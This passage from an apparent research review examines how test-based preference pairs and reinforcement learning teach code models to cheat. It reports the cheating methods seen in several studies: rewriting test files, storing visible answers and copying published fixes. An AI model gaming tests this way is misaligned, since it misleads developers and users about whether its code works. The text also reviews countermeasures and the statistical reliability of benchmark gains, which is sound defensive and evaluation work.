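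Difficulty may increase cheating beyond what the formula predicts, since a model that cannot solve a task may try to pass the tests another way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave twenty coding tasks to eight models and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same trend in puzzle games with adjustable difficulty. But a cheating attempt can enter the chosen side of a pair only if it passes the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating made up a smaller share of passing programs on the harder of two benchmarks.

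Zhou and colleagues also gave programs credit for merely running, by training on valid Python programs that failed at least one test. Pass@1 did not change, but the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 by 5.2 points and the eight-attempt score by 3.3 points.

### How a few cheating examples affect later training

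*Countdown-Code* uses a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another that contains the test, and it returns both. It can therefore either solve the puzzle or change the files so that the test passes anyway. Because the arithmetic is easy to check separately, Khalifa and colleagues could tell exactly which passes were real.

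In one experiment, researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, typically on puzzles that o4-mini had failed to solve. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the whole set and trained them further with GRPO, using the test result as the main reward.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, but several others did with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96% in the final evaluation, and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on most puzzles. But Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

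When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other treatment. So the cheating examples, not fine-tuning in general, caused the later cheating.

The share of cheating examples also mattered. Each set had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 40% with the smallest share and roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. Llama 3.2 3B ended near 80% in every case but reached that rate sooner when its data contained more cheats.

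The habit also appeared on ordinary programming tasks. The next table shows the share of programs that cheated among those that passed the visible tests. Each problem had up to three visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after both stages | LeetCode, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

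A language model assigned these labels, with moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated by overriding the test, while on HumanEval the trained models mostly cheated by storing the visible answers, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick.

None of this training used pairs. However, the filter that kept the 15,599 solutions is the same one that labels programs as chosen, so the cheats would have been labeled chosen too. On a puzzle that the model cannot solve honestly, the pair would train it to prefer a cheat to an honest failure, which is arguably worse than training it only to imitate the cheat. The experiment is most relevant to developers who use DPO before reinforcement learning, because a small share of cheats might have little visible effect after DPO but a large one after reinforcement learning.

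The cheats in *Countdown-Code* came from a stronger model than the one being trained. Developers who sample from the model they are training start with the cheats it already produces, so if it rarely cheats, few pairs in the first round will contain cheats.

### What happens when tests reward cheating directly

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether training a model in good conduct protects it when later training rewards misconduct. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments chosen because they rewarded cheating. They then measured cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. The cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the benchmark's LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on its repository tasks.

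Other copies of the model had first learned a written set of rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. They still learned to cheat on ImpossibleBench, and mixing questions about the rules into about a quarter of the later training made no difference. But on single-turn text tasks, which were unlike the coding environments, these models cheated about half as often as the model without the rules.

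The 38% figure comes from one model in environments that all allowed cheating, so it is not an estimate of what ordinary tests would produce. The failure of the rules is more informative for people who build preference pairs, because it suggests that if the chosen programs include cheats, an instruction elsewhere in the training data to be honest may not cancel their effect.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on hard coding problems raised the pass rate under an exploitable checker well above the rate under a strict one.

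In *Pessimism's Paradox*, which does not concern code, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-14B on general chat preferences at three values of β, then trained it further against learned reward models on school mathematics. Their measure of damage from exploiting the reward models rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased. They conclude that a higher β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, makes later exploitation worse. However, three settings are very few, and three values fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The proposed cause is also doubtful, because the models' outputs were almost equally varied at all three settings before the second stage. The study gives no reason to change β for pairs built from tests.

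### Do stronger tests reduce special-casing?

No published experiment appears to have varied the strength of a test suite, trained models on the resulting preference pairs and counted how often the models special-case the tests. The two closest studies used reinforcement learning and measured how many tasks the models solved.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 repository tasks and found that on 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

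The old, weaker tests would have looked better from the training results alone. By step 250, the model had solved 40.9% of its training tasks in all eight attempts with the old tests and 29.0% with the new ones. Each version had only one run, so some of the difference on the benchmark could be chance.

The SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding tests to 143 of 512 tasks. Across three training seeds, scores fell by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both within the variation between runs. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false passes. Most tasks also got no new tests, whereas Liu and colleagues chose tasks with loose test suites and strengthened every suite. Some wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so a model could have written fewer wrong patches without scoring higher.

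### Countermeasures

Withholding the tests from the model works mainly against special-casing. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 60 of 700 rollouts inspected from a model after reinforcement learning contained cheating patterns, and 56 of those stored sample answers. But 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. If developers had used the hidden tests to build preference pairs from these rollouts, nearly all the cheats would have been rejected. With only the sample tests, many could have been chosen.

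*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) applies a simple version of this rule by dropping any task whose only public test already appears in the question. Withholding tests does not prevent careless code. The agents in SWE-Gym never saw the grading tests, but a quarter of their passing patches were still wrong.

Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to agents. In *Arctic-SWE*, a Qwen agent found the published fix or its tests in 19 of 60 trials when it had access to the network and the repository's full history, and in none of 60 when it had neither. Stronger tests would not catch this copying, because a copied fix is usually correct. A pair with a copied fix as the preferred response could still teach the model to search for the answer.

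Extra tests written by a language model need checking before use. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. The solution is to run each new test on the reference fix and the wrong patch, and to keep the test only if the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. With this check, the procedure produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. Such tests also make pairs like A over B possible.

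Developers can also inspect the chosen programs for stored answers. This takes less work than inspecting every rollout, and there are several ways to do it:

1. Search the code for inputs and outputs copied from the tests. This is fast but can reject good programs. The one passing rollout with a cheating pattern in *X-Coder* also contained a correct general algorithm, and the stored answers had no effect.
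2. Run the program on new inputs and compare it with a trusted solution. This catches B directly, along with careless code, but the trusted solution has to exist.
3. Ask a language model to read the program, as Khalifa and colleagues did. This needs no trusted solution, but some labels will be wrong.

Developers can guard against interference with the tests by grading every rollout with a clean copy and comparing the files before and after the rollout. In *Countdown-Code*, that comparison would find every cheat, because cheating there requires changing a file.

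*Countdown-Code* also compares removing cheats from the data with treatments during reinforcement learning. Reducing the reward for detected cheats brought the cheating rate below 20% and let the model keep improving at the puzzles. A larger penalty also lowered cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to alter the test suppressed cheating too, but its true success rate fell to about 40% with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one. Removing the cheats beforehand gave the best result and required only one pass through the data. Developers can filter a fixed set of preference pairs in the same way, as long as they repeat the filtering whenever they sample new pairs.

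## Do the gains hold up under stricter tests and on other tasks?

Most of the gains reported so far were measured on HumanEval and MBPP, whose test suites let some wrong programs pass. If preference pairs built from weak tests teach a model to write careless code, part of its gain on these benchmarks will come from additional wrong programs that pass the tests. One way to check is to run the same programs on a stricter test suite.

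### The same problems with more tests

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the problems from HumanEval and MBPP and add tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built HumanEval+ with a tool called EvalPlus. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per problem. It then alters these inputs, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. It runs the reference solution to get the expected answers. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. For MBPP+, *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) gives an average of 105 tests, up from 3.

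The extra tests caught faulty programs, including one by ChatGPT that had passed every original test. It should return the elements common to two lists in sorted order, but it sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which does not keep the order. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% to 73.2%) but higher on the new ones (67.1% to 63.4%). The developers also rewrote 18 of the 164 reference solutions because they were defective.

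A gain should shrink a little on the stricter tests even if training taught the model nothing bad. If 9% of the programs that pass the original tests before training fail the extra tests, about 9% of the newly passing programs will probably fail them too, so a 10-point gain becomes about 9 points. Only a larger drop suggests that the preference pairs rewarded careless code.

### How the labelling rule affects the gain

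The most relevant experiment is the ablation in *CodeDPO*, where Zhang and colleagues built pairs from the same kind of generated programs and tests but changed the rule for ranking the programs. The paper gives only scores, so the differences in the table are calculated from them. Each is the change from the model's starting score in percentage points, with HumanEval first and HumanEval+ second.

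| Rule for ranking programs | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | MagiCoder-S-DS | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must pass all generated tests | +3.2 / +1.2 | +3.0 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +1.8 |
| Number of tests passed | +5.7 / +2.4 | +5.5 / +2.4 | +1.8 / +3.0 |
| Mutual scoring | +10.5 / +9.4 | +10.4 / +7.9 | +8.5 / +5.5 |
| Random pairs | −10.2 / −10.4 | – | −26.2 / −27.4 |

For DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, the gains from the two simpler rules shrink by more than half on the stricter tests, while the gain from mutual scoring, in which programs and tests rate each other, shrinks by only a tenth. MagiCoder-S-DS shows much the same pattern. On Phi-2, the simpler rules gain more on the stricter tests than on the original ones, and mutual scoring loses a third of its gain. The results for the first two models suggest that handling doubtful tests better teaches a model to solve the task and not merely to pass the tests, but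 the Phi-2 results don't support this.

The pattern also rests on very few programs. Before training, about five of DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's programs passed HumanEval but failed HumanEval+. That number rose to eight after training under the all-tests rule, ten after training on test counts and about seven after mutual scoring. The last two rules therefore differ by only about three programs.

Another experiment in *CodeDPO* suggests that the rule may not be the cause. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on half of the mutually scored pairs, it gained 5.1 points on HumanEval and 3.1 on HumanEval+. The gain shrank by 40% even though the rule was the same.

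DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's gains did not shrink under stricter tests on MBPP as they did on HumanEval. From MBPP to MBPP+, they rose from 0.0 to 0.2 points under the all-tests rule, from 1.0 to 1.8 for test counts, and from 4.0 to 4.8 for mutual scoring. The original MBPP suite has only three tests per problem, so if careless code explained the shrinkage on HumanEval, the gains should shrink at least as clearly on MBPP. Phi-2's results also differed between the benchmarks. Under the stricter tests, its gain from the all-tests rule grew from 0.6 to 1.8 points on the HumanEval problems but fell from 3.8 to 0.6 on the MBPP problems.

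Small differences in MBPP scores are unreliable in any case, because the two rows of the table may come from different versions of the benchmark. Each model wrote one program per problem, so every score should be a whole number of solved problems divided by the total. The scores for mutual scoring (61.37% and 53.43%) fit a set of 378 problems, while those for test counts (58.39% and 50.37%) fit a set of 399.

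Random pairs give a much clearer result, with scores dropping by 10 to 27 points. Such pairs put the worse program on the chosen side as often as the better one, and when the worse one is chosen, the supervised term in the *CodeDPO* loss trains the model to imitate it. The size of the drop shows that the test results carry a lot of useful information, whichever rule is used to extract it.

### The same pairs on eight models

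Zhang and colleagues trained eight models on the mutually scored pairs. The table again gives differences in percentage points. Its last column covers DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagiCoder-CL-7B | +9.1 | +6.1 | +5.3 | +3.3 | +8.5 |
| MagiCoder-S-CL-7B | +7.3 | +10.4 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| MagiCoder-DS-6.7B | +9.1 | +9.1 | +5.8 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
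| MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B | +10.4 | +7.9 | +4.0 | +4.3 | +0.8 |
| Phi-2 | +8.5 | +5.5 | +3.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | +10.5 | +9.4 | +4.0 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | +12.2 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 | +1.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | +12.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 | +3.8 | +1.2 |

Most of the improvement holds up under stricter tests. The average gain is 10.0 points on HumanEval and 8.1 on HumanEval+, which adds more tests. The HumanEval+ gain would be about 9.1 if passing programs failed the extra tests at the same rate as before training. On MBPP the average gain is 3.8 points, and on MBPP+ it is 3.5, which is slightly higher than the same calculation would predict.

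StarCoder2-7B is the exception, solving 21 more problems on the original tests but only 7 more on the stricter ones. Before training, 9 of the 58 programs that passed the original tests failed HumanEval+, and afterwards 23 of 79 did. For MagiCoder-S-CL, the number of such programs fell from 9 to 4. Both models trained on the same pairs, so the pairs alone cannot explain the difference. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 kept nearly all its gain.

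If anything, the rejected programs seem to matter more under stricter tests. Zhang and colleagues also trained three of these models simply to imitate the best program for each task. DPO beat imitation by 1.8, 3.0 and 3.7 points on HumanEval and by 2.6, 2.7 and 4.9 points on HumanEval+. Each difference is only three to eight problems, but there is no sign that contrasting good programs with failing ones mainly produces incorrect code that passes the weaker tests.

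*CodeDPO* also reproduces *Code-Optimise*, which trains only on MBPP problems. The reproduced method raised the MBPP scores of seven of the eight models, with an average gain of 1.7 points across all eight. On HumanEval+, it lowered the scores of six models, and the average across all eight fell by 1.9 points. A team with a competing method ran this comparison, so the size of the loss deserves some caution. Still, the result suggests that a gain on problems similar to the training set is weak evidence of a gain on other problems, even when both sets consist of short Python functions.

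### Results from other methods

The main results in *PLUM* come from KTO, which doesn't require preference pairs, so only the DPO columns of the next table show the paper's results with pairs. Each cell gives the change on the original benchmark, then the change on its stricter version.

| Model | DPO, HumanEval | DPO, MBPP | KTO, HumanEval | KTO, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | +2.5 / +2.4 | +3.5 / +3.0 | +2.5 / +2.4 | +3.3 / +1.8 |
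| DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | +5.1 / +5.5 | +1.5 / +0.3 | +6.3 / +5.5 | +3.3 / +2.3 |
| MagiCoder-DS | +1.2 / +1.2 | +0.5 / +1.8 | +4.8 / +5.5 | +4.2 / +4.8 |
| MagiCoder-S-DS | +1.9 / +3.1 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +3.7 / +3.1 | +4.7 / +4.9 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | +3.1 / +4.2 | +2.5 / +2.7 | +3.1 / +4.2 | +4.3 / +2.7 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | −1.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +1.2 / +2.5 | +0.3 / 0.0 |

The average DPO gain rises from 2.1 points on HumanEval to 2.7 on HumanEval+, and the average KTO gain rises from 3.6 to 3.9. On MBPP+, the DPO gain stays at 1.4 points, and the KTO gain falls by about as much as expected without any change in the model's behavior.

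These gains are much smaller than those in *CodeDPO*, partly because all six models were already instruction-tuned. When *PLUM* applied KTO to untuned base models, scores rose far more. CodeQwen's base model, for example, went from 51.8% to 70.1% on HumanEval. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to 67.7%, so most of that rise does not depend on comparing passes with failures. Training only on the programs that passed lowered the average over the four benchmarks for four of the six instruction-tuned models, whereas KTO raised it for all six.

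*DSTC* reports a larger gain on the stricter tests for one model and a smaller gain for another. With DPO, the 15-billion-parameter model gained 2.4 points on HumanEval and 4.3 on the stricter HumanEval+. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model gained 2.5 and 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues did not train the larger model with plain DPO, so its gains cannot be attributed to the selection rule.

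### What other benchmarks add

HumanEval+ can expose careless solutions, but it contains no new kinds of problems. LiveCodeBench uses recently published competition problems, which are less likely to be in a model's training data and often require a nontrivial algorithm. BigCodeBench tasks require programs that combine calls to many software libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data science libraries and uses a different format from HumanEval and MBPP.

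In *PLUM*, KTO improved the overall LiveCodeBench score of all five models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagiCoder-S-CL | 29.9 → 38.1% | 1.0 → 1.8% | 0 → 0% | 11.4 → 14.3% |
| MagiCoder-DS | 35.2 → 55.6% | 3.6 → 13.1% | 0 → 2.2% | 14.0 → 25.8% |
| MagiCoder-S-DS | 48.6 → 52.1% | 12.1 → 15.5% | 0.1 → 0.1% | 22.6 → 25.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 49.6 → 45.8% | 9.9 → 13.7% | 0.4 → 1.2% | 21.9 → 22.3% |
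| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 42.7 → 43.0% | 18.8 → 23.2% | 0.9 → 3.0% | 23.2 → 25.8% |

Every model except MagiCoder-DS gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points overall. MagiCoder-DS scored far below the related MagiCoder-S-DS before training and level with it afterward, so training may have fixed a specific weakness, such as the format of its answers. Every model improved on the medium problems, which is hard to explain if the models only learned to pass easy tests.

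*CodeDPO* reports similar figures for MagiCoder-S-DS, this time trained on pairs. The model improved from 48.1% to 53.1% on easy problems, from 10.7% to 16.3% on medium ones and from 0.1% to 0.7% on hard ones. The two methods use different tests and losses, but they improved the same model by about the same amount, and neither helped much on hard problems.

The BigCodeBench results are weaker. *DSTC* with DPO raised the 33-billion-parameter model's score from 50.9% to 51.6% on the version of the benchmark that describes each task in a structured comment inside the code, but lowered it from 42.0% to 41.0% on the version that uses ordinary language. The scores on the hard subsets rose by 2.7 and 3.4 points, but each subset has only 148 tasks, so the gains amount to four and five tasks.

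On DS-1000, all eight models in *CodeDPO* improved overall, seven of them by less than two points. The eighth, MagiCoder-CL, gained 8.5 points, more than half of which came from the NumPy problems, where it had started unusually low. Some scores on individual libraries fell despite these overall gains.

| Library | Problems | Models that improved | Unchanged | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
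| Pandas | 291 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| NumPy | 220 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Matplotlib | 155 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Scikit-learn | 115 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| SciPy | 106 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 68 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| TensorFlow | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Most of the TensorFlow losses are one or two problems, but MagiCoder-S-CL lost five of the 20 it had solved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their training data contained few examples of PyTorch and TensorFlow. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. If the losses are real, training on other kinds of code must also have displaced something the models knew. The eight losses out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models share the same 45 problems and training pairs and so are not eight independent tests.

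### How much could be chance

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points. Many of the results above come from a single training run and use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token and so writes just one program per problem.

Take the largest gain in the ablation, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's rise from 31.5% to 42.1% under mutual scoring. If the two scores came from separate sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be

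$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.315\times 0.685}{164}+\frac{0.421\times 0.579}{164}}\approx 0.053$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which puts the gain between 0.2 and 20.9 points. This interval is too wide, because both scores come from the same problems, and a problem that is hard for the model before training is usually hard for it afterwards. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing two models problem by problem. The papers do not publish results for each problem, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of a single score. This rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3.8 points here, which narrows the interval to between 3.2 and 17.9 points.

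So the gain is very probably real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than five. Wang calculates that for a model that solves half of HumanEval, a paired difference must reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the *CodeDPO* gains on HumanEval exceed that. None of the gains for the six *PLUM* models compared above is that large, although DPO raised the HumanEval+ scores of five of them and lowered none.

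The shrinkage in the ablation is far too small to detect on HumanEval. With test counting, ten programs passed the original suite but failed the stricter one, compared with about seven with mutual scoring. If those programs answer different problems, the margin of error on the difference of three is about eight programs. A benchmark would need roughly 1,200 problems for a difference of the same proportion to be significant. Developers could also sample many programs for each existing problem and average the results, which, according to Wang, can reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

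Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Before preference training, MagiCoder-DS scores 66.5% on HumanEval in *PLUM* but 57.9% in *CodeDPO*. This 8.6-point gap is almost as large as the gain *CodeDPO* reports for the model, from 57.9% to 67.1%. The papers also differ in training data, number of tasks and length of training, so a higher final score does not show which way of making pairs was better.

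All the models in these comparisons are small, with at most 33 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or 2024. More recently, Nechnech and colleagues used test-based pairs to train four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that had already been trained extensively on code, and plain DPO changed very little. HumanEval scores changed by at most one problem, HumanEval+ scores changed by at most two, and LiveCodeBench scores rose by 0 to 1.2 points. The researchers trained only lightly, with LoRA and one pass through the data, so heavier training might have achieved more. One of the models, with 3 billion parameters, solved 86% of HumanEval before DPO, so it had only 23 problems left to solve.

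Nechnech and colleagues also repeated some of their training, using KTO and their function-level method but not DPO. Over three random seeds, KTO's scores for the 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on HumanEval and 0.7 on HumanEval+. These figures measure variation from randomness in training, but not how much the scores would change on another 164 problems, which is the larger uncertainty in most of the results above.
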